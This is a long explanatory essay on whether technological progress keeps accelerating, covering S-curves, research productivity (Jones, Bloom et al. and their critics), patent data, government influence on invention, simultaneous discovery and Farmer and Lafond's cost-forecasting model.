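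Modis accepts that S-curves stack, but he expects a lull between one curve and the next, like the dent in the example. He also thinks that the small curves fit inside a larger S-curve, which eventually levels off too. In his view, each small curve is shorter as the larger one nears its end. He says that if a worker loading computers onto lorries noticed the names on the boxes changing three times as often as before, the worker could infer that the technology was about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil takes shorter generations as a sign of acceleration, so the shortening alone can't settle which of them is right.

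Growth can also pass from one S-curve to the next without a visible plateau. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* cites Pearl and Reed's suggestion from a century ago that this happens if a new and higher ceiling replaces the old one early enough. It can then be impossible to tell from the total alone whether growth follows one curve or several.

Computing per dollar has kept growing through several changes of method, but the airspeed record has stalled. Astral Codex Ten describes how successive gains from propellers, turbojets and ramjets stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason, or enough freedom from regulation, to build a successor. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane, had flown about twice as fast in 1967. Whether a new curve begins therefore depends partly on whether anyone will pay for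 it.

### What it would take to name a date

In his 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues against people who answer every forecast of AI progress by saying that exponentials become sigmoids, or S-curves. He agrees that they do, but says forecasters keep placing the bend at the time of their forecast. United Nations forecasters, for instance, repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and the rates kept falling. He makes the same criticism of *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which fit an S-curve to AI data and projected a plateau in the near future.

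Alexander thinks forecasters should model the process that produces a trend. If they can't, he thinks they should fall back on Lindy's law, under which a trend of unknown cause will on average last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, the chance that a trend of age T lasts at least another s years is T/(T + s). If the rapid scaling-up of AI is dated from 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

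The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts an early plateau. But it is poor at predicting when the plateau will come, because the answer depends on when the trend began, and Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start. The rule also assumes that the forecaster came upon the trend at a random moment in its history. That may be wrong, because people mostly study trends that have recently become dramatic.

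A ceiling known from outside the growth data, even roughly, would work much better. In the table's formula, a quantity reaches half its ceiling after about 2 · log₂K years, which is 20 years for a ceiling of 1,000 and 27 for a ceiling of 10,000. A tenfold error in the ceiling therefore moves the date by less than seven years.

The efficiency of electric light has such a ceiling. Engineers measure it in lumens per watt, and the lumen is defined by the sensitivity of the human eye. A lamp that turned all its electricity into the green light the eye sees best would give 683 lumens per watt, the maximum possible. An ordinary LED bulb gives roughly 100, which leaves fewer than three doublings. If efficiency were doubling every ten years, that trend would have to end within 28 years, and sooner for white light, whose limit is lower. The price of light could keep falling after that if bulbs or electricity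 became cheaper.

In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil estimates that computing per dollar can still improve trillions-fold before it reaches physical limits. Even a trillion-fold improvement would take 40 doublings, or 68 years at the recent pace of one every 1.7 years, so physical limits give no reason to expect a plateau by 2045. Modis expects computing to stop improving far short of Kurzweil's limit because people will no longer want more of it, just as they stopped asking for faster cars, but he does not measure that demand.

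Growth can slow much sooner if one of its inputs is about to run out. If spending on AI chips kept growing as fast as it did between 2023 and 2025, it would exceed the output of the world economy, a little over $100 trillion a year, in about six more years. Spending growth must slow before then, and so must any progress that depends on it, unless better chips or methods make up the difference.

Even a good model of a growth process may not predict when the growth will end. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's Covid-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when lockdown had already begun to bend the curve. The lockdown brought the epidemic under control in 26% of the fits compatible with the data, and only slowed the spread in the other 74%. The curve bent in both cases. When they repeated the analysis with error-free artificial data, the forecasts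 still diverged. Cases in Spain peaked around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March.

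## The view that steady progress needs ever more research

A technology can grow exponentially for decades, with no sign of the bend that Modis looks for, even as each further step gets harder. The economist Charles Jones argued in 1995 that this was true of the whole US economy. Research effort had grown enormously, yet productivity was rising no faster than before. On this view, progress stays exponential only if research effort keeps growing. If it stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen, even if the technology were not close to any limit.

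### The idea production function

Growth economists use an idea production function, a formula for how much new technology a given amount of research yields. A simple version goes back to Paul Romer in 1990:

(dA/dt)/A = αS

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by TFP. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and α is research productivity. The left side is the percentage growth rate of technology. Romer treated α as a constant, so in his model a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing exponentially forever. Doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate.

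Growth did not speed up as research expanded, so Jones let research productivity depend on how far technology had already advanced:

(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β)S

Past discoveries give researchers better tools but also use up the easy finds. The exponent β captures the net effect. If β is 0, the formula is Romer's, and it matches Kurzweil's simplest model, in which knowledge grows in proportion to itself. If β is below 0, each percentage gain gets easier and growth accelerates. Jones thinks β is above 0, which would mean each percentage gain takes more research than the last.

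Suppose technology grows at a constant rate g. For that to continue, A^(−β)S has to stay constant. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg, so S has to grow at the rate βg to make up for it. Therefore

g = (growth rate of S) / β.

With β at 3 and research effort growing by 4.5% a year, technology grows by 1.5% a year and doubles in about 47 years.

A country can expand research faster than its population for a while by employing a larger share of its people as researchers, but that share can't exceed 100%. In the long run, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, unless machines take over the work. If the population grew by 0.5% a year, technology would grow by 0.17% a year and take more than 400 years to double. With a fixed number of researchers, technology would keep improving, but not exponentially. A would eventually grow in proportion to t^(1/β), which is a straight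 line if β is 1 and the cube root of time if β is 3.

The two formulas also imply different effects from government research subsidies. In Romer's, a subsidy that permanently raises the number of researchers also permanently raises the growth rate. In Jones's, the same subsidy speeds up growth for a time, but growth then falls back to the rate that population growth allows. The country still ends up with better technology than it would otherwise have had.

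### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

Economists who preferred Romer's formula replied to Jones that a bigger economy makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers working on each product might not have risen. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by examining individual technologies. Many of the details below come from their 2017 working paper.

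"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing R&D spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If a company spends $100 million in a year when these men earn $50,000 on average, it has 2,000 "effective researchers", however it splits the money between salaries and equipment. Dividing by earnings prevents a general pay rise from looking like extra research. It also gives less talented researchers less weight, provided that they earn less.

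For Moore's law, they added up the research of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, using patents to estimate how much of the conglomerates' research concerned semiconductors. They took growth in transistors per chip to be a steady 35% a year, continuously compounded, or a doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell 18-fold. Other ways of counting the relevant research gave falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Intel's figures alone would have given a 347-fold fall, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

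| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | Fell 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Wheat yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | Fell 12-fold | 6.8 |
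| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold | – |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | Fell 4.8-fold | – |
| Sales of 469 listed US firms | Three decades | 3.8-fold | Fell 9.2-fold | 1.1 |
| US economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold | 3.4 |

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on better seed grew many times over, so yield growth per unit of research fell. Research on pesticides and other crop protection grew more slowly, and including it makes the fall smaller and, for cotton, turns it into a rise.

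For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life gained instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years. In 1985, the United States gained more than eight years of life per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, the gain was just over one year. The gain per trial had risen until the mid-1980s, so research in a field may get easier before it gets harder. Publications are also a rough measure of research effort. When Bloom and colleagues counted all cancer publications instead of only trials, research productivity fell just 1.2-fold over the whole period.

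The evidence from firms is weaker. A company's sales growth can slow because a rival takes its customers, even if its research is as productive as ever. The figure in the table also leaves out firms whose sales shrank over a decade. Including them, and counting any growth rate below 1% as 1%, only reduced the fall from 9.2-fold to 7.9-fold.

For the whole economy, the measure of research effort was investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books and films. By this measure, research productivity halved about every 13 years. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

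Each estimate of β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in the technology. For chips that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, the lowest value in the table apart from cotton's. Each 1% improvement in chips therefore made the next only slightly harder. Research productivity fell quickly because the industry improved chips so fast, and demand for better chips made the extra research worth paying for.

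Some of the decline might come from duplication. When many laboratories chase the same idea, twice as many researchers may find fewer than twice as many ideas, even if good ideas are still plentiful. Economists allow for this by raising S to a power below 1. A power of ½, which Bloom and colleagues consider extreme, halves the growth rate of effort. Even then, effort for chips rises 4.2-fold instead of 18-fold, and research productivity falls by the same 4.2-fold factor.

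### Why discoveries might get harder

The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves offered one reason in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review that challenged Kurzweil. As scientists study a natural system such as the brain more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They thought it would hold back human-level AI however fast computers became, because programmers would first need to understand intelligence much better.

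Patent records contain signs of a similar burden. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. He argued that people have to learn more and more before they can make new advances.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had exaggerated the brain's complexity. He calculated that the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes, and concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. He also disputed the idea that software lags behind hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one production-planning problem. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

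The genome argument puts an upper limit on the information needed to grow a brain, but a short set of instructions can still produce something that takes enormous effort to understand. The software example is better evidence of rapid progress. However, it leaves out how much research went into the new algorithms, so it doesn't show whether each improvement was harder to find than the last.

The AI researcher François Chollet built a small simulation of the same idea in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each able to put in the same total effort, and take the most valuable set of discoveries still available to them. Over 100 runs, the first researcher averaged 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded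 that exponentially growing difficulty cancels out exponentially growing resources and leaves progress linear. He expected the same for the founding of new fields. He also argued that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless its computing resources kept growing exponentially.

His linear progress may be the same as Jones's exponential progress in a different unit. If a = ln A, Jones's formula becomes

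da/dt = αSe^(−βa).

Each equal step in a now makes the next one harder by the same factor. When research effort grows exponentially, a can rise linearly while A rises exponentially, much as chess programs gained Elo points steadily while their computing power multiplied. Chollet had no data on the pace of science beyond his impression that physics had not become 50 times better between 1940 and 1990. His simulation also assumes a finite stock of discoveries, which Kurzweil disputes.

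### Does the unit decide the answer?

In *Must-Read*, a note on an early draft by Bloom and colleagues, the economist Bradford DeLong (2017) asked why anyone should expect a percentage gain to take the same amount of research at every level. Chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense, and the draft estimated that research effort had risen 25-fold. So 25 times as many researchers were adding 32 million times as much density as the first doubling had, which in absolute terms is over a million times more per researcher.

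*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, an online critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, makes the same objection with newer figures. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement, which they call a convenient definition. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For chips, the answer is yes. This is the right question to ask about Kurzweil's claim, because his claim is about exponential growth. But the result does not mean that researchers have fewer or worse ideas than they used to.

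The unit also matters much less for corn than for chips. Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields have grown by a roughly constant number of bushels per acre, not a constant percentage. Meanwhile, research on corn seed grew 23-fold, so research productivity measured in bushels still fell about 23-fold, instead of 52-fold.

Guzey and colleagues also criticise the change of unit in medicine. If economists choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady, the output of ideas is constant by construction, and any rise in the number of researchers is counted as a fall in their productivity. This is a fair criticism of comparisons between fields, but within one field it is still informative that maintaining the old pace takes many more people.

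They also question the 18-fold figure for chips. Counting only semiconductor research reduces it to 8-fold. If half of that research had nothing to do with packing more transistors onto a chip, the increase would be 4-fold. If talented people had also left for software, so that the average researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, there would be no increase. And if older, more bureaucratic companies also made each idea twice as hard to bring into production, ideas themselves would have become twice as easy to find.

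Guzey and colleagues present this as a robustness test, and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling really stayed constant. Their assumption about talent also overlaps with the adjustment for earnings, which already gives lower-paid researchers less weight. Growing bureaucracy would be a reason for lower research productivity other than a shortage of ideas.

Case studies of single technologies can't refute Kurzweil, because he expects each method to run into diminishing returns and a new one to replace it. Bloom and colleagues' strongest objection is that research productivity has also fallen across the whole economy, which includes new industries. But they measure that fall using total factor productivity (TFP), which can decline even while technology improves. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500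 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled.

TFP is a poor guide to any one decade or country. But if research productivity had stayed constant while effort rose 23-fold, TFP growth would have risen 23-fold too, for instance from 1.5% to about 35% a year. Statisticians may miss a good deal of progress, but they are unlikely to have missed that much. We can be far more confident that research productivity fell than that it fell exactly 41-fold.

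### Patents per dollar of research

Growth can also be lower than expected because good inventions fail to spread. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately examined how well firms turn research into ideas and how ideas relate to growth. They measured ideas using patents, which they matched to Census Bureau records of US private employers from 1977 to 2021.

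Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the mid-2010s, but among companies listed on the stock market alone, they fell. To check whether patent quality had fallen, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with personal computers and the Internet, then dropped, but finished above their starting level. A company that raised its R&D by 10% got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s.

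One of their tests is less favourable. They checked whether the average firm was getting fewer patents for a given amount of research, using 18 combinations of patent measures, research measures and samples of firms. Only two combinations showed a clear long-run decline, though one of them used the most familiar measures, ordinary patent counts and R&D spending.

The relationship between patents and growth did not weaken either. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The decline was in growth unrelated to a firm's own patents. Fort and colleagues found that, after adjusting for patents and for firms' size and age, average growth in sales per worker rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its initial level. They suspect that firms now benefit less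 from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at shutting out rivals.

An article in the magazine Asterisk blames markets more broadly, arguing that companies invent as well as ever but earn less from their inventions. It cites research by Ryan Decker and others, who found that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before but that less productive firms gained market share. It also cites a 2025 version of the Fort study, which found that the stock-market value of the average patent had fallen.

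The patent results contradict Jones less than the paper's title suggests, because they count inventions rather than measure percentage improvement. In his formula, each researcher produces αA^(1−β) new ideas. If β is ½, this number rises with the square root of existing knowledge, so doubling knowledge would raise it by 41%. That is close to the rise in patents per dollar, yet exponential growth would still require ever more researchers. If patents are a fair count of ideas, the results are evidence against a β above 1 but not against a β above 0. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents per dollar need not mean a faster-growing stock of patents. They add that the stock has grown faster since the 1970s, which they think is evidence against ideas becoming scarcer.

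A patent shows that an examiner accepted an invention as new, but the invention may not have greatly improved the best technology available. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find. Their growth results are also correlations, and a patent can raise its owner's sales by keeping out a competitor, without making the economy more productive.

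### How to tell the two explanations apart

If discovery is the bottleneck, hiring more researchers would help, and the think tank EIG points out that AI that can do research would help too. If inventions are failing to spread, making it easier for new firms to enter the market or speeding up adoption would help more than additional research.

In farming, discovery can be measured separately from adoption. Bloom and colleagues measured yields on working farms, which could stagnate even if breeders kept producing better seed, because farmers might not buy it. Researchers could instead run field trials, growing each year's new varieties under identical conditions, and divide the gain in yield by the effort spent on breeding. This would measure discovery alone. If trial yields kept pace with research while farm yields fell behind, the problem would be adoption.

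The existing data on chips come close to such a test. The number of transistors on a new chip does not depend on how many people buy it, so slow adoption can't easily explain why each doubling takes more research.

For the economy as a whole, Fort and colleagues want to trace how ideas spread between firms, industries and countries. This would require data on how many firms adopt an invention and how much each of them gains. If fewer firms adopted each invention but adopters gained as much as before, ideas would be getting harder to turn into growth. If just as many firms adopted each invention but their percentage gains shrank, Jones's explanation would fit better.

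## Whether governments set the pace of technology or only follow it

Governments can raise the research effort in Jones's formula by paying for more of it, and they can help or hinder the spread of inventions. The dispute over whether they also set the pace of technology is about what would have happened without them. If a private firm or another country would have made the same invention a year later, the government's funding had little effect beyond determining who got the credit.

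### Institutions and choices

People who think institutions set the pace can point out that sustained progress is recent. For most of history, an occasional discovery raised incomes for a while, and then growth levelled off. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025), Joel Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of creative destruction, in which better products drive out older ones and hurt the firms that sold them.

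Mokyr's first prerequisite is knowing why a technique works. Before the Industrial Revolution, people often knew that a technique worked but not why, which made it hard to build on. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, describes the loop that Mokyr sees behind the change: science improved technology, technology gave scientists better instruments, and printing made useful knowledge cheaper to obtain. This resembles Kurzweil's feedback between tools, but Mokyr adds a second prerequisite, a society open to change. New machines ruin people who own the old ones, and those people ask politicians for protection. If they get it, the loop can stop. Naudé finds the account useful but thinks Mokyr underrates the role of expropriation in Britain's take-off.

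Aghion and Howitt's model, in its simplest form, gives the growth rate as

g = λn · ln γ,

where n is the number of researchers, λ is the number of innovations each makes per year, and γ is the factor by which one innovation improves a product. If an innovation arrives every five years on average and makes the product 10% better, growth is 0.2 × ln 1.1, or about 1.9% a year. Governments can change n through subsidies, patents and competition rules. Left alone, firms may do too little research, because later inventors build on their work for free. They may also do too much, because part of what an innovator earns is simply profit lost by the previous leader.

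In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments, above all the US government, have funded risky early work on technologies before private investors did. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the Internet and satellite positioning, both of which grew out of US military projects. Such histories show that public money came first, but not how long the technologies would have taken without it.

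Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more concerned with the direction of technology than its pace. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they argue that powerful people choose which technologies get built, and that engineers could use the same skills to build either machines that replace workers or tools that make workers more productive. They want governments to influence that choice, for example by changing US taxes that favour buying equipment over hiring people. Acemoglu and Aghion have also argued for carbon taxes and research subsidies to steer inventors towards renewable energy. Naudé objects that they too readily assume one source of energy can replace another.

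### Technology on a schedule

Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar runs through two world wars and the Great Depression without an obvious break, which he takes as a sign that the trend doesn't depend on political events. But a large setback could be hard to see on the chart. If a war had stopped all improvement for four years in the 1940s, when the doubling time was about three years, the machines built just afterwards would have delivered about 2.5 times less computing per dollar than otherwise. His fitted curve rises by more than 14 powers of ten over the twentieth century, so that loss would have lowered the line by less than 3% of the chart's height. Governments also paid for some of the 1940s machines on the chart, including Colossus, which the British government built to break German codes, and ENIAC, which the US Army funded.

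The writer Kevin Kelly argues more broadly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, that once the supporting technologies exist, the next step emerges "as if on cue", and if one inventor doesn't take it, another will. He thinks the transistor had to appear in roughly the period it did, though its materials could have been different. On his blog, The Technium, he writes that sooner or later somebody will build a prototype of almost anything, jetpacks included, but that few inventions will come into wide use. So governments could have great power over how widely inventions spread, even if they couldn't change when inventions appear.

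In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop. The conjecture does not specify when. On this view, funding one field may bring its results sooner, but the neglected capabilities still arrive, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture would be false if some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if nobody ever developed one that they could have.

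The completion conjecture often does little to support the argument that governments don't matter. Bostrom allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time, or there might be only "a slow and steady trickle of invention". Someone can therefore accept the conjecture and still think that governments speed up or delay technologies by centuries.

### What simultaneous invention can show

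Kelly's claim about dates rests mainly on how often different people invent the same thing at about the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in 1922, and Robert Merton counted 261 in 1961. Merton added that people had been independently noticing this pattern since the early nineteenth century. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists can't show how common it is, because their compilers didn't try to survey all ideas.

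Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, looked for rivals to the inventors of about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. He counted a description or a failed attempt only if it could plausibly have worked, and tried to leave out copies. He found rival efforts for 105 inventions (55%), and for 72 (38%) more than one effort succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries, for example, discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The rate of rival efforts hardly changed over the period. Potter had to make many judgement calls about who knew of whose work, but his errors would have to be very large for multiple invention to be rare among famous inventions.

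Simultaneous discovery is rare in ordinary research. Clancy estimates from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics that a researcher had about a 2.5% chance of being beaten to publication on any given project. The figure for protein structures is 2.9%, and disputes over who invented first affected about 0.02% of US patents. He thinks a yearly chance of 10% may be more realistic for important problems, because they attract more people.

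These rates imply very different delays. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is h each year, the chance that nobody has made it after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. With h at 2.5%, a lost discovery has a 60% chance of still being missing after twenty years. With h at 10%, that chance falls to 12%, and rediscovery becomes more likely than not in under seven years.

This is good evidence that single inventors of important things are replaceable, but much weaker evidence about governments, because h depends on how many people are looking, who pays them and whether the law lets them work. Frank Whittle, an officer in the Royal Air Force, and Hans von Ohain, who worked for a German aircraft maker, both had jet engines running by 1939. Without one of them, the jet would probably have come only a little later. But both countries were rearming, and without that demand both projects might have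 moved more slowly. If a change of policy cut h from 10% to 5%, the time for an even chance of discovery would double to more than thirteen years.

Potter's sample also contains only things that somebody invented, so it can't show what everyone missed. Some inventions are hard to schedule because they come from accidents or failed experiments. The legal scholar Mark Lemley notes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that this was often the case when an invention really had a single inventor.

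A more direct way to study timing is to ask how much earlier an invention could have come. Potter has since done this with help from the AI model Claude, and Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most inventions came quite soon after they became possible. Powered flight needed an engine with enough power for its weight. One arrived around 1880, so somebody might have flown in the late 1880s, but the Wright brothers didn't fly until 1903. Stethoscopes, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, however, came far later than they could have. These judgements are difficult because a single material or manufacturing process can hold up an invention that otherwise looks ready, as the blog The Roots of Progress warns.

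Fifteen years is a short delay in the history of flight, but a technology that doubles every two years improves about 180-fold in that time. A study of this kind also takes the earlier inventions as given. If a government had sped up the development of the light engine, the aeroplane would have been possible sooner too.

Wars come closer to an experiment, because they cut scientists off from one another. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. According to a comparison of paper titles that Clancy describes, the two camps' research topics grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for twenty years on a problem related to work that Soviet mathematicians had already done. Yet the opening of Soviet mathematics had no clearly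 dramatic effect on the quality of the field. Perhaps both sides had already found the most important results, or those results had leaked.

On The Technium, Kelly also cites as evidence that technologies appeared in a similar order on ancient continents with little or no contact. But technologies can appear in a similar order at very different times in different places. No society in the Americas was smelting iron by 1492, more than 2,500 years after people in western Asia had begun to use it widely.

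### Competition between states

A government that could slow technology at home may choose not to for fear of falling behind a rival. Suppose two rival countries start equally rich, but one admits new technology and grows by 2% a year, while the other protects existing trades and grows by 1%. After fifty years the first is about 1.6 times as rich and can pay for a larger army. The second has to copy it, give way to it, or risk defeat, and the technology is likely to spread in any of these cases. Some people fear for the same reason that a country that restrains its own AI companies will hand the lead to a rival.

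The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. He offers it as a foundation for technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops and shapes society with some independence from human choice. He thinks the answer depends partly on scale. People seem to choose their technology when one country is studied closely over a few years, but over centuries and across many countries, competition limits which choices can last. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016), the historian William McNeill similarly credited the interaction of markets and military force with speeding up technology since about 1500.

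Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested part of the argument on twenty technologies, such as railways and telephones, in nearly 160 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among several states than when a few held most of it. They explain this by arguing that rulers usually give in to the groups that new technology would hurt, unless they fear foreigners more. In 1931, for example, Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up.

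These results concern diffusion. Milner and Solstad cite estimates that most countries get 90% or more of their technology-based productivity growth from abroad, so a threatened government can often copy the technology it needs without developing anything new. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that even great powers rise less by inventing first than by spreading new technology through their whole economies. Competing governments also have more power together than alone. One country's refusal to develop a technology may achieve little, but if every country capable of developing it refuses, none has to fear a rival that has it.

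### Ming China and divided Europe

The usual example is the contrast between China and Europe in the fifteenth century. From 1405 to 1433 the Ming dynasty sent the admiral Zheng He with huge fleets as far as East Africa. The court then ended the voyages and kept restricting private overseas trade. One government ruled all of China, so no rival ruler could continue the voyages. In Europe, Christopher Columbus took his plan to Spain after Portugal's king turned him down. Jared Diamond made the comparison famous in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), and Mokyr also thinks Europe's political division helped inventors escape the interests that opposed them.

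Historians have several reasons to doubt that this explains why Europe pulled ahead. Zheng He's voyages were costly displays of imperial power, and the Ming also had to pay for defense against the Mongols on the northern border. Private merchants kept trading despite the court's ban, which was relaxed in 1567. Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were still about as prosperous as Europe's in the mid-eighteenth century, and that coal and American land then helped Europe pull away. If he is right, a decision made in the 1430s explains little about a gap that opened three centuries later. Europe had also been politically divided for most of the thousand years before 1500 without leading the world, and India was often divided without having an industrial revolution.

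Military technology fits the competition argument better, though the dates are later. The historian Tonio Andrade finds that Chinese armies kept improving their guns through centuries of frequent war and fell badly behind only during the long peace between about 1760 and the Opium War of 1839. China was also unified during much of the earlier period, so the number of dangerous enemies may matter more than whether one government rules the country.

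### Predictions that history can test

The two views differ most clearly on what follows a large and lasting change in public research funding. If governments set the pace, the doubling time should change for the technologies they fund, compared with similar ones they do not. If governments only follow, companies and foreign laboratories should make up for a cut, and performance should return to its earlier trend. An intermediate outcome is a one-time delay that leaves the doubling time unchanged. For a technology that doubles every two years, a five-year interruption leaves performance about 5.7 times lower at every later date. Lengthening the doubling time from 2 to 2.5 years eventually has a larger effect, leaving performance 4 times lower after twenty years and 16 times lower after forty.

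A ban is informative mainly when every country that could develop the technology imposes one, since proponents of both views expect a ban in one small country to barely slow the most advanced work. If competition is as strong as determinists think, at least one of the capable countries should abandon its ban within a few years whenever the technology is feasible and useful. A pause of several decades would be strong evidence that competition is weaker than they think, provided that the technology really was feasible and useful.

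If rivalry between countries speeds up the improvement of technology as well as its spread, the best performance achieved anywhere should improve more slowly when one power dominates. Testing this would require repeating Milner and Solstad's comparison with data on how well technologies perform instead of how widely they are used.

Clancy suggests a test that uses the separate histories of Soviet and American mathematics. Researchers could take the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never circulated abroad and count how many had a counterpart in the West. If many had counterparts that appeared within a few years of them, that would support Kelly's schedule. Counterparts that appeared decades apart would fit Bostrom's conjecture but not the schedule. Few counterparts would suggest that what mathematicians found depended on where they worked and whom they were allowed to talk to.

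## How fast individual technologies improve, and whether time or production drives it

Judging whether a policy changed a technology's pace is hard without knowing how steady that pace normally is. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) examined cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and tested how accurately extending the past trend would have predicted later costs.

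### A trend with lasting shocks

Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Real costs are less regular, so Farmer and Lafond add random shocks. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and nₜ is that year's shock, with a standard deviation of K. With a drift of −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% in a year without a shock. This process is a random walk with drift, so its shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive this year and the drift stays the same, the expected cost in every later year is also 20% higher than it would have been. A forecaster who instead fits a straight line to the logarithms of cost assumes the cost will soon return to the line.

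To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the yearly changes over the last m years and extend that trend from the latest cost. The forecast can miss because new shocks accumulate, and also because old shocks distorted the estimate of the drift. The error in y has a variance of roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m),

where τ is the number of years ahead. New shocks contribute the τ, and the misjudged drift contributes the τ²/m. If the forecaster has five yearly changes to go on, the two are equally large five years ahead. Beyond that, the misjudged drift matters more.

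Farmer and Lafond tested this by forecasting the past. From every possible date in each record, they used only the latest six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. One bad year tends to follow another, so they added a correction for persistent shocks. They chose the size of the correction to match the forecast errors, and it is larger than the average estimate from the individual records. The match in the size of the errors is therefore weaker evidence for the model than the match in how they grow.

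The forecasts improved when they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes. This is consistent with each technology improving at a roughly constant rate, since older data would be misleading if rates kept changing. There are signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. This could happen if some of the technologies were levelling off in an S-curve, but few records are long enough to test this.

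### A forecast for solar panels

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt.

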